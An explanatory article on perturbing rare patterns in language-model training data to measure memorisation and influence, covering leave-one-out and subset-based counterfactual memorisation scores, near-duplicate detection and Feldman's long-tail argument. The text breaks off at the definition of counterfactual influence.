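# Perturbing rare patterns in training data to trace what a model learned from them

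## The counterfactual question and three ways to change training data

A language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it can do comes from the documents it was trained on. Training blends these documents into a single set of numerical weights, so it is hard to tell from the finished model which documents produced which abilities. Researchers can investigate this experimentally by perturbing the training data. They deliberately change the data (the perturbation), run the same training procedure again and compare the new model with the old one. The new model is the counterfactual model, the one the same procedure would have produced from different data.

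The method suits rare patterns, meaning strings, facts or grammatical constructions that appear only a few times in the training set. A researcher may be able to find every document that contains a rare pattern, and few other examples contain the same information. When a million documents contain a phrase, deleting one of them changes almost nothing, whatever the model learned from that document.

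### A sentence that occurs once

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) describes a case that shows why the comparison is necessary. The model was Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, trained on a public, searchable text collection called the Pile. Given medical text ending in "AST: aspartate aminotransferase (i.e. SGOT:", the model continued with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and then spelled out the next abbreviation, ALT, in the same format. The continuation matches a training document word for word. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the work, the sequence occurs only once in the Pile.

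The most common test of memorisation checks whether a model given the opening of a training text reproduces what follows. By that test, this sentence counts as memorised after a single exposure. But a model that had never trained on the sentence might also produce it, because its parts are frequent in medical writing and the prompt has already set the pattern for combining them. The output is the same string in both cases, so examining it can't show whether the model memorised the sentence.

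Testing a model that has not been trained on the sentence settles whether the sentence was needed. Huang and his colleagues had such a model because Pythia's developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. A checkpoint from before the sentence appeared in training could already complete it, so the sentence was not needed.

This case is not isolated. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted from a training set the exact sequences that a model could complete, then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences, often because the filter had missed near-duplicates, which are copies with almost identical wording.

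Using an earlier checkpoint in place of a counterfactual model takes little compute, but only a success is easy to interpret. The checkpoint succeeds here, so the later exposure was unnecessary. A failure could have come from the missing sentence or from all the other training the checkpoint had not yet had. Separating these causes requires training two models that differ in the sentence and as little else as possible.

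### Loss, accuracy and the noise between runs

Comparing two models requires a finer measure than "completed it" or "did not". A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 nats when $p$ is one half and zero when $p$ is 1. If the average loss over a passage falls by 0.02 nats per token, the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities has risen by about 2%.

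Per-token accuracy is a coarser measure than loss. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compute it by giving the model the true preceding tokens at each position and counting how often its most probable next token is correct. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy does not change, though the loss falls by 0.4 nats. Exact completion of a long string is coarser still, because a single wrong token makes the whole completion count as a failure.

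Two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. Training involves random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed fixes them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied fifty Pythia runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent across seeds, except for two outlying runs whose loss had spiked during training. But agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one model is trained with a sentence and another without it, under different seeds, their answers to a question could easily differ even if the sentence had no effect.

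Fixing only some of the randomness does not reduce the variation between runs much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a small model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. With five runs each, the ranking means little, but either source alone clearly produces most of the spread. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason: early in training, even a tiny disturbance makes otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity fades quickly.

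The obvious remedy is a seed-matched twin, a run with the same seed and data as another except for the perturbation. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) built unusually strict twins. They trained models of 124 million weights from scratch and changed one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The paired runs were bit-for-bit identical up to that step, so every later difference traces back to that row.

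However, a difference that traces back to the row doesn't necessarily reflect what the row contained. By the end of training, a row of random keyboard characters had moved the weights about as far from the twin's as a row of fluent prose had. Sharing a seed also no longer cancelled any appreciable noise on the study's main measure, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between two models' weights. A twin is most useful soon after the change. Studying the finished model still requires several pairs, and Speck and Shepard trained eight seeds per condition.

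Data order seems to matter less when the perturbation comes late in training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, left the first 4 trillion tokens of training unchanged and re-ran only the last 50 billion for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's released run served as the twin. One exposure to a document improved the model's predictions of it by 0.0221 nats per token on average, relative to a matched held-out document. The result was again 0.0221 when they replaced the twin with another official run that used a different data order. All these runs start from the same checkpoint, well past the chaotic early phase of training, which probably explains why the data order mattered so little.

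### Removing, inserting and replacing

Researchers remove text to learn whether the model needed it. Removal directly addresses the question about the enzyme sentence, and it is the only one of the three perturbations that tests what naturally occurring text did for a model. Its weakness is that the search for the text can miss instances. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed the grammatical construction in "a beautiful five days" from a corpus of 100 million words. Their search pattern found 2,448 instances, about 0.02% of the utterances. They replaced the removed text with repeats of other sentences, so that a smaller training set could not explain the result.

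Inserting text shows what a controlled amount of exposure is enough to do, such as how many copies it takes before a model can reproduce a passage, or how long the effect lasts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights, a standard one and a perturbed one whose data also contained book passages, biographies and test questions. They assigned texts at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller sets had fewer levels), and first deleted 7,540 training documents that matched the insertions so that the counts would be accurate. Random assignment separates the effect of repetition from the effect of the kind of text. In ordinary web text, sentences that recur often differ in kind from those that occur once, so one cannot tell whether a model reproduces a sentence because it was repeated or because it is simple. The result applies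 directly only to the inserted text, not to documents that were already in the training data.

Researchers use replacement to learn which property of a text mattered. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general recipe: choose test questions that the model gets right, find the training documents that seem relevant to them, edit those documents and retrain from a checkpoint. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model can name the capital of France because "Paris" and "France" appear in the same documents. Researchers can test this by editing only the few tokens needed to stop the two words from appearing together. Misra and Mahowald also used replacement, changing every "a beautiful five days" in one version of their corpus to "a five beautiful days", an order that English does not allow. If models had learned the scrambled order equally well, that would have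 weakened the claim that they learned the real one from related English grammar.

These three methods overlap. When the length of training is fixed, any data added replaces other data, so comparing runs with and without the addition measures the effect of the whole swap. Banaei and colleagues state that their insertion is a substitution, since their documents took 24,081 of about 12.2 million slots in the training sequence. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the passage under study was 194 tokens long, but it was part of a 1,024-token row that replaced an ordinary row. An altered run therefore differed from the matching unaltered run by the whole row, and they had to compare two altered runs with each other to isolate the passage.

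### Three choices that fix the question

"What did this sentence do to the model?" does not yet have an answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, list what is missing: the behaviour $B$ that one measures, the change $\mathcal{P}$ that one makes to the data, and the training process $\mathcal{T}$ that one reruns afterwards. With these fixed, the influence of training example $k$ on the model's behaviour at a query $q$ is

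$$I_k(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,B(M'_k, q) - B(M, q)\,\big]$$

where $M$ is the actual model, trained on the unaltered data, and $M'_k$ is the counterfactual model that results from the change to example $k$. A positive value means that the change to the data increased $B$. The sign takes some care with removals. If $B$ is the probability of a correct answer and deleting an example lowers it, the influence is negative, and the example was supporting the answer.

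For the enzyme sentence, $B$ could be the log-probability of the continuation or whether the model gets it exactly right. The change could be deleting that one sequence, or deleting every passage that spells out the same abbreviation. The process could be training from scratch, or resuming from a checkpoint shortly before the sentence came up. Deleting the one sequence could easily do nothing while deleting all the related passages did a great deal. Those results would not contradict each other, because they measure the effects of different changes. Li and colleagues show that altering any of the three choices can change how training examples rank by influence, even when the calculation is exact.

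The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the randomness of training, and it is where most of the expense lies. Splitting a data set in two at random and training one model on each half gives a single comparison for every example, since each example is in one half and not the other. *TRAP* (2026) points out that such a comparison is an unbiased estimate of the effect of including the example, but a noisy one, because it carries the accidents of that particular split and those two runs. The alternatives are to train many models or to estimate the counterfactual model's behaviour without retraining; counterfactual simulation covers both. (The "counterfactual simulatability" of a model's explanations, which *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measure, is a different subject despite the similar words: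 it concerns how well an observer can predict a model's answers to new questions from its explanations.)

### Two hypotheses and the range between them

The first hypothesis about the enzyme sentence is that the model memorised the example. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) appears to give the first formal definition of memorisation, for models that assign labels. Under this definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it fits the label well even though the label is hard to predict from the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to language models as counterfactual memorisation, which is how much better models predict an example when it was in their training data than when it was not. The second hypothesis is that the model used shared structure, meaning regularities that many different training examples carry, so that no single example is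 needed to learn them.

Memorisation and reliance on shared structure predict different results when a passage is removed from the training data. If the model memorised the passage, its performance there should drop to the level the remaining data can support, with little change elsewhere. If it relied on shared structure, removing the passage should make little difference unless the related material is removed too. Similarly, if all instances of a construction are removed, a model that only stores instances should be at chance on new ones, whereas a model that builds the construction from related ones should still do better than chance.

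Insertion separates the hypotheses in a similar way, since memorisation improves predictions only on the inserted text, while shared structure also improves them on similar text. Banaei and colleagues found both effects. Held-out research papers, which neither model had trained on, gained 0.0421 nats per token over the twin, apparently because the new data contained so many other papers of the same kind. Matched papers that they inserted gained a further 0.0232, so the shared effect was larger. A researcher who had looked only at the inserted papers would have attributed the whole gain to memorisation.

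The hypotheses are therefore better thought of as ends of a range. Misra and Mahowald describe some of the steps along it. A model could have stored "a beautiful five days in Texas" and nothing more. It could accept other states in place of Texas, or go further and accept "an astonishing 200 pages", which shares almost no words with the original. Further still, it could also reject "a blue five pencils", which has the right form but is bad English. Their measurements also fall between the ends. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests on new instances, those trained without the construction passed 47%, and guessing would have passed 6.25%. The instances helped, but models trained without them still had nearly two thirds of the margin over chance.

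Memorisation and generalisation can both contribute to a single sentence. Huang and colleagues found that when a model completes the opening of the first Harry Potter book with "thank you very much", the word "thank" depends on the Dursleys in the prompt, but "much" depends only on the "thank" and "very" just before it. Similarly, *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that in models that had memorised some wrong answers, the components that do the general computation appear to be a subset of those that recall the memorised answers. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks require both.

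Nadkarni and colleagues stress that a property can have a causal effect on a behaviour, in the standard sense, without being its only cause, and that the behaviour need not vanish when the property does. A drop in performance after a removal shows that the removed text contributed, and the size of the drop shows how much, given everything else that stayed in the training set.

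## What counts as a rare pattern, and how rare patterns are found

Researchers have to define what they are removing from a training set before they can say what was left in it. They can usually define it in more than one way, because the same sentence can be rare under one description and common under another.

### One sentence at three levels

One of the news articles in Zhang and colleagues' data begins "Investors in Digital Realty Trust, Inc. (DLR) saw new options begin trading this week". Unless another website copied the article, this exact string of characters occurs only once, because the company and the date fit a single notice.

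The sentence is common as a template. The same website published these notices for one company after another, and another notice in the data begins "Investors in Abercrombie & Fitch Co. (ANF) saw new options become available today". The notices are nearly identical apart from names, dates and prices. Wikipedia has templates too, such as its many short articles stating that some place in Virginia is an unincorporated community in some county.

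The construction in "saw new options begin trading" is moderately rare. It is much less common than a plain subject, verb and object, but much more common than the construction in "a beautiful five days". It has a verb of perception, then a noun phrase, then a bare verb, as in "we heard the door slam". English speakers use it regularly, in novels as well as financial notices.

Each level requires removing different text: one article, every notice of that type, or every sentence in which someone sees or hears something happen. As with the enzyme sentence, each removal addresses a different question.

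There is also no natural cut-off between rare and common patterns. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of language models on uncommon words, sorts words by how often they occur in the training data, from more than 512 times down to once. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted the names of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo 2 13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and the vast majority appear far less. The counts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Frequency falls smoothly under this law, so "rare" means little unless a study gives the count and the level at which it counted.

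### Precision, recall and the cost of a missed instance

Precision is the share of a search's hits that are genuine, and recall is the share of all genuine instances that the search finds. Suppose a corpus of 10 million sentences contains 1,000 instances of a pattern, and a search returns 1,100 sentences, 900 of them genuine. The search's precision is 82% (900 of 1,100) and its recall is 90% (900 of 1,000).

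In a removal study, missed instances usually do more harm than false positives. Deleting 200 sentences that lack the pattern removes one sentence in 50,000 from the corpus, and a control run with 200 random sentences removed can show whether that matters. But the 100 missed instances stay in the corpus, so the new model trains on them. If it still handles the pattern, the researcher may credit related grammar when the model learned from the missed instances. A hundred instances can matter, given that Banaei and colleagues could measure the effect of a single exposure.

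False alarms are a serious problem when they are related to the pattern. A loose search for "a beautiful five days" might also delete phrases like "a good many days", which could have taught a model part of the construction. Removing the pattern would then seem to harm the model's learning more than it did. When the aim is to count a pattern rather than delete it, both kinds of error distort the count.

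Precision is easy to check by reading a sample of the hits. Recall is harder to check because the missed instances are among the sentences the search did not return. In the example above, a random sample of 10,000 of these sentences would contain an average of 0.1 missed instances. To check recall, researchers can instead run a second, looser search and see what it adds, or test the method on a collection in which they already know every instance.

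### Searching for strings and near-duplicates

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) built such a collection from old American newspapers. Newspapers reprinted news agency stories within a narrow range of dates, so annotators could find essentially all the copies by reading every front-page article from 973 newspapers on a few chosen days.

The simplest search counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. It counts exact matches without error, but it can miss altered copies of a text because one changed word or scanning error breaks a run. In the newspaper data, 19% of the true pairs of copies had no run of ten words in common, and 31% had no run of fifteen. OpenAI used runs of thirteen to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data. On these newspapers, that rule would have missed between 19% and 31% of the pairs. Web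 text is cleaner than scanned newsprint, so the losses there are probably smaller, but Silcock and colleagues also found web copies that standard methods miss, including some produced by news aggregators and machine translation.

Near-duplicate search tolerates small changes. It usually relies on Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair among 2 million documents would take about 2 trillion comparisons, and a method called MinHash avoids most of them. A hash function turns each n-gram into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their n-grams, so the two documents have the same minimum with probability $J$, their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with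 many hash functions and arranges the minima in $b$ groups of $r$. It compares two documents in full only if they agree on a whole group, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-J^{r})^{b}$$

With 20 groups of 5, a pair with $J = 0.8$ is almost always selected for comparison, while a pair with $J = 0.3$ is selected about 5% of the time. The copies in the newspaper data had an average similarity of only 0.3, measured on three-word runs. Looser settings find more of them but require more comparisons and produce more false matches.

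Zhang and colleagues used MinHash to find candidate pairs of near-duplicates and edit similarity to confirm them. Edit similarity is commonly computed by dividing the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from 1. With a threshold of 0.7, about 38,000 of their 2.01 million news articles had at least one near-duplicate. Under this definition, a short report scores at most 0.5 against an article twice as long that contains all of it, so the method misses such quotation and abridgement.

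Neural networks that learn to place copies close together detect copies better than hashing or n-gram comparison. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect grouping, Silcock and colleagues scored hashing at 73.7, a full comparison of n-grams at 75.0, and their two neural methods at 91.5 and 93.7. Some of the gap between hashing and the neural methods comes from tuning, since *RETSim* (2023) reported 78.3 for MinHash, a hashing method, on the same articles.

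### Searching for constructions and facts

A construction has no fixed words, so a search for one has to use grammar. A tagger labels every word with its part of speech, and the researcher searches for a sequence of labels. Misra and Mahowald searched this way for phrases like "a beautiful five days". For the options notice, the sequence might be a form of "see" or "hear", any adjectives, a noun and a bare verb. Taggers make mistakes with ambiguous words, such as "duck" in "I saw her duck", which may be a bird or an action. The sequence also misses "saw new options on both companies begin trading", because "on both companies" separates the noun from the verb.

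A parser, which identifies how the words of a sentence depend on one another, can connect "saw" to "begin" across that gap. But parsers learn from annotated text that contains few examples of rare constructions, so they are likely to make more errors on the sentences the researcher wants. Tags and parses work best for collecting a broad set of candidate sentences, which people then read and check.

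The usual shortcut for counting facts is to count co-occurrences. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever its two entities appear in the same sentence and assumes that the sentence states the fact. "She flew from Paris to the south of France" would therefore count as a mention of Paris being the capital of France. The method misses mentions mostly when a name has several forms, such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". Reducing words to their dictionary forms greatly improved the matching. A search that could not be carried out can also make a fact look rare, so *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which uses co-occurrence counts to score a model's factual claims, records such failures separately from searches that found nothing.

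*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) found that the precision of string search fell as low as 27% when an entity's aliases were added to the search. A text about the Buffalo Bills football team may call it "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", so searching for these aliases finds more of the mentions, but it also brings in false matches, since "Buffalo" may mean the city. The team instead annotated all of English Wikipedia in advance, using its hyperlinks, a program that matches names to entities, and another that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. Precision stayed above 97%. Of the 400 million mentions, at least 82 million came only from the program that resolves such phrases, so a search for names would probably have missed many of them. Annotating the 3.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of OLMo 2's training data, took eight high-end processors five days.

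### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman worked out a theoretical reason to expect models to memorise rare examples. The argument is for programs that assign labels, such as species names for photographs.

Suppose the data are a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle in one kind of light, and the subpopulations' frequencies have a long tail. Suppose also that the learning algorithm has no prior information about which subpopulations are frequent and cannot reliably predict a subpopulation's label before training on an example from it. A training set of $n$ examples will then contain many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation.

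Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around $1/n$, which Feldman calls atypical. Similar examples have a fair chance of turning up later, so fitting the label improves accuracy. Other singletons are outliers, from subpopulations so rare that fitting them hardly improves accuracy. One example is not enough to tell the two apart, so an algorithm that does not fit singletons, to ignore the outliers, loses accuracy on the atypical subpopulations.

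Feldman's theorem puts a price on this:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of unfitted singletons})$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over its possible frequencies. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training set is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. So $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once, which is the share of future examples expected to come from it.

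With 50,000 examples, 50,000 subpopulations and Zipf's law, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the model fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its error. If there are ten equally likely labels, a model that guesses the singletons' labels gets 90% of them wrong. This adds $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or about 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15%. The added error depends on the shape of the tail. If all the rare subpopulations had frequencies far below $1/n$, there could still be many singletons, but failing to fit them would add almost no error.

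The argument also holds for noisy labels, as long as the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any other label. A model cannot predict a singleton's label from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the label to fit it.

### Does the argument hold for text?

The proof assumes that subpopulations do not overlap and that every member of a subpopulation has the same label. It also requires what Feldman calls coupling, which means that what the algorithm learns from one example carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. Without coupling, memorising an example would help only with that example, which may never come up again.

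The first two assumptions fit text poorly. In Feldman's terms, the enzyme sentence was a singleton that the model could already predict from other subpopulations. Most openings also allow many continuations, so they have no single correct label.

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) brought the argument closer to language by studying a simplified task of predicting the next symbol in a sequence. They proved that any sufficiently accurate algorithm must store a constant fraction of the information in its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. A singleton contains both useful and useless details, and the algorithm has no second example it can use to tell them apart. The proof again assumes independent subpopulations, which they call a significant simplification for natural language,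 but they expect weaker versions to hold without this assumption.

Even if the theorem applied fully, it would describe only what the best algorithm must do, and real training may fall short of that. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can often reach a lower loss on a rare fact by predicting a generic continuation than by predicting the true name.

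The experimental support in text comes from classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) estimated memorisation scores for training examples in three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. The most memorised reviews were atypical. In the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, an average of 36% of phrases were positive, against 23% across all negative reviews. On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy markedly more than removing the same number at random. Feldman's argument predicts this result, but assigning one of a few labels is a much simpler task than predicting text.

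### Memorised examples in new combinations

In Feldman's account, memorising an example helps a model with other examples of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, asked whether it can also help with combinations of memorised examples that never occurred in training. Their networks took three images as input, mostly handwritten digits, and had to output the sum of the three labels. The researchers took ten images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and gave each an arbitrary value from 0 to 9. Each of these images appeared in exactly one training input. The test inputs each contained two of the ten.

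Three of the four networks processed each image separately and then combined the results by addition, a linear layer or a small two-layer network. The fourth mixed the three images from its first layer onwards. Each network was trained with and without weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Here, weight decay made the networks fit their training data less exactly.

| How the network combines the images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
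|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixed from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

For the first three networks, weight decay raised the test loss by a factor of five to sixteen, although the training loss rose only from about 0.001 or less to at most 0.05. The fourth network also fitted its training data almost perfectly without weight decay, but still failed on the new pairs. So memorising the images was not enough, and the network also needed a structure that let it reuse a stored value in a new sum.

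Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models, using the fact that most training examples contain at most one rare feature. Once the weights of the common features are fixed, whatever they leave unexplained in an example with one rare feature gives that feature's weight. A linear model with the correct weights then gives correct outputs for any combination of features.

The experiment's test reused the same ten images, so it shows generalisation to new pairs but not to new drawings of the same characters. Weight decay also affects more than memorisation, so some of the damage could have come from its other effects. The networks were small, and none was a language model.

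In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) report a comparable result in language models. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on invented facts that linked each pair of names with a meaningless placeholder instead of a word such as "mother". They then briefly fine-tuned it to answer an ordinary question about half of the pairs. The probability of the right answer to the same question about the other half rose from 0.18 to 0.79. For facts about authors, longer rote training before fine-tuning also led to better answers to reworded questions. However, the model went through the invented facts 20 times, so they were hardly rare in its training.

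These results complicate the choice between memorisation and shared structure, because a model can store a rare example and use shared structure, such as the rule for adding, to apply it to new cases. Deleting one of the Omniglot images, for example, would presumably hurt every new sum that contains it, because the network had memorised the image. A removal that hurts performance on new cases therefore doesn't rule out memorisation.

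### Clean probes, but an unusual sample

What a model learned from a rare pattern is easier to trace because few other examples carry the same information and removing the pattern barely changes the rest of the corpus. If every sentence containing the word "the" were deleted to study how a model learns it, the remaining text would no longer resemble English, and the new model would differ from the old one in many other ways. Deleting a few thousand sentences out of many millions avoids this problem.

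The same properties make rare patterns unrepresentative. The examples with the highest memorisation scores in Zhang and colleagues' study were mostly odd text, such as capital letters, tables and foreign languages. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) similarly found that the most memorised texts in a training set without duplicates typically contained non-English words. Zhang and colleagues also found that no single training example appreciably influenced the model's predictions on a typical news article outside the training set. Most of what a language model does seems to resemble the news article case, where experiments that remove one example at a time can detect little.

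Findings about rare patterns may also transfer less well between model architectures. In *LongTail-Swap*, scores differed much more between architectures on rare words than on frequent ones.

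## Removing a document and testing the model on it

Feldman defines a training example's memorisation score as the probability that a model trained on the whole data set labels the example correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without that example does. Researchers can measure this by training models both ways and comparing them, which they call leave-one-out.

Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute because every example needs its own set of retrained models, large enough to average out the randomness of training. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and 50,000 images, that comes to about 5 million runs. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) used leave-one-out on text in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently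 Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, with models of 124 million weights trained on Wikipedia articles. They covered only 50 short sequences, which still took 50 retrained models per seed.

### One set of models for all documents

Feldman and Zhang avoided retraining for every example by changing the comparison slightly. They trained a few thousand models, each on a different random subset of the data. Each example therefore has a group of IN models, which trained on it, and a group of OUT models, which did not.

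Zhang and colleagues carried the idea over to text in a paper that they first circulated in 2021 and published in 2023. Let $S$ be a random subset of the training set, $A(S)$ the model that the training procedure $A$ produces from it, and $B$ the measured behaviour, here per-token accuracy. The counterfactual memorisation of a document $x$ is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[B(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[B(A(S), x)\big]$$

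Both averages run over the choice of subset and over the randomness of training. To estimate the score, researchers train $m$ models on independently drawn subsets and subtract the mean for the OUT models from the mean for the IN models:

$$\widehat{\text{mem}}(x) = \bar{B}_{\text{IN}}(x) - \bar{B}_{\text{OUT}}(x)$$

A researcher can score every document with the same $m$ models because the training subsets are chosen at random. Any other document appears about equally often in the subsets used to train one document's IN and OUT models, so its effects cancel on average in the subtraction. To score that other document, the researcher only has to regroup the models and test them on it. The number of training runs depends on how precise the scores need to be, not on how many documents there are.

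The invented figures below show eight models, each trained on a random half of a collection, and two of the documents in it.

| Model | Trained on A? | Accuracy on A | Trained on B? | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.62 | yes | 0.85 |
| 2 | yes | 0.55 | yes | 0.82 |
| 3 | yes | 0.66 | no | 0.83 |
| 4 | yes | 0.57 | no | 0.79 |
| 5 | no | 0.41 | yes | 0.86 |
| 6 | no | 0.33 | yes | 0.83 |
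| 7 | no | 0.38 | no | 0.82 |
| 8 | no | 0.32 | no | 0.80 |

Document A has an IN mean of 0.60 and an OUT mean of 0.36, so its score is 0.24. The accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.050 among the IN models and 0.042 among the OUT models, which gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{IN}}^2}{m_{\text{IN}}} + \frac{s_{\text{OUT}}^2}{m_{\text{OUT}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.050^2}{4} + \frac{0.042^2}{4}} \approx 0.033$$

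The models clearly memorised something from A, although the true score could easily be 0.20 or 0.28. Document B scores 0.84 − 0.81 = 0.03 with a standard error of 0.013, and four IN and four OUT models are too few to reliably distinguish this score from zero. With 100 IN and 300 OUT models and the same spread, A's standard error would fall to about 0.006.

Unlike leave-one-out, the score describes training on a subset. Suppose only two documents in a collection contain some fact, and each model trains on a random quarter of the collection. About three quarters of the OUT models for one document also lack the other, whereas leave-one-out always keeps the other document. Small subsets therefore make documents look less replaceable than they are in the full training set. Larger subsets come closer to leave-one-out but leave fewer OUT models. Feldman and Zhang chose subsets of 70%.

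They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection of tiny labelled photographs. About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points.

### Which texts score high

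Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million weights. Every model trained on a random 25% of the documents sampled from its collection for 60 epochs, or full passes through that subset. Each document therefore had about 100 models that trained on it (IN models) and 300 that did not (OUT models).

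By the end of training, the news models correctly predicted 47.6% of the tokens in their own training articles and 31.1% in held-out articles. The average score across all articles is the average accuracy on articles in the training set minus the average accuracy on articles outside it. It should therefore be about 0.165, so a score of 0.15 is ordinary in this experiment.

The highest scores were far above the average. An old press report in capital letters about job discrimination against Jews scored 0.65, and a page that mixes English and Arabic scored 0.58, as did a recipe for pork soup. News reports of particular events mostly scored lower but still above the average. For example, a story about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. The notice about options in Digital Realty Trust scored 0.036, because the OUT models had learned its template from notices about other companies. Documents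 with many near-duplicates generally scored low for the same reason.

Scores also differed between websites. The United Nations digital library, with its many multilingual documents, and a site of television listings had high scores. A site that generates a similar page for every American postal code had very low ones.

The hardest texts have low scores, even though other documents help least with them, because even the IN models failed to learn them in 60 epochs. Scores are highest for texts of intermediate difficulty, which the OUT models predict badly but the IN models can learn. Easy texts have limited scores because the OUT models already predict them well. If the OUT models get 81% of the tokens right, for example, the score cannot exceed 0.19. A low score can therefore mean either that the model didn't need the document or that it never learned it, and distinguishing the two requires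 the separate means for the IN and OUT models.

Memorisation grew throughout training. About 59% of the news articles had memorisation scores that rose at every stage the researchers checked, and no article's score fell by more than noise or early instability could explain. All but 0.5% of articles scored above 0.1 at some point, but only 15% ever scored above 0.2. Most articles were therefore moderately memorised, with a long tail of strongly memorised ones.

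To find out how many models the method needs, Zhang and colleagues scored the documents with separate sets of models and compared the rankings. The rankings differed a good deal when the sets were small, but the correlation between them was levelling off near 1 by 96 models per set. The ranking from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the 400 included those 192.

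Individual documents' scores can be imprecise even when the ranking of two million documents is stable. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) also checked individual scores. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 questions and answers. The standard deviation of the scores became negligible at about 500 models.

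### Tracing a prediction to its source

The same models can also measure what a document did for predictions of other texts. The counterfactual influence of a training document $x$ on a text $x'$ is

$$\text{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[B(A(S), x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[B(A(S), x')\big]$$

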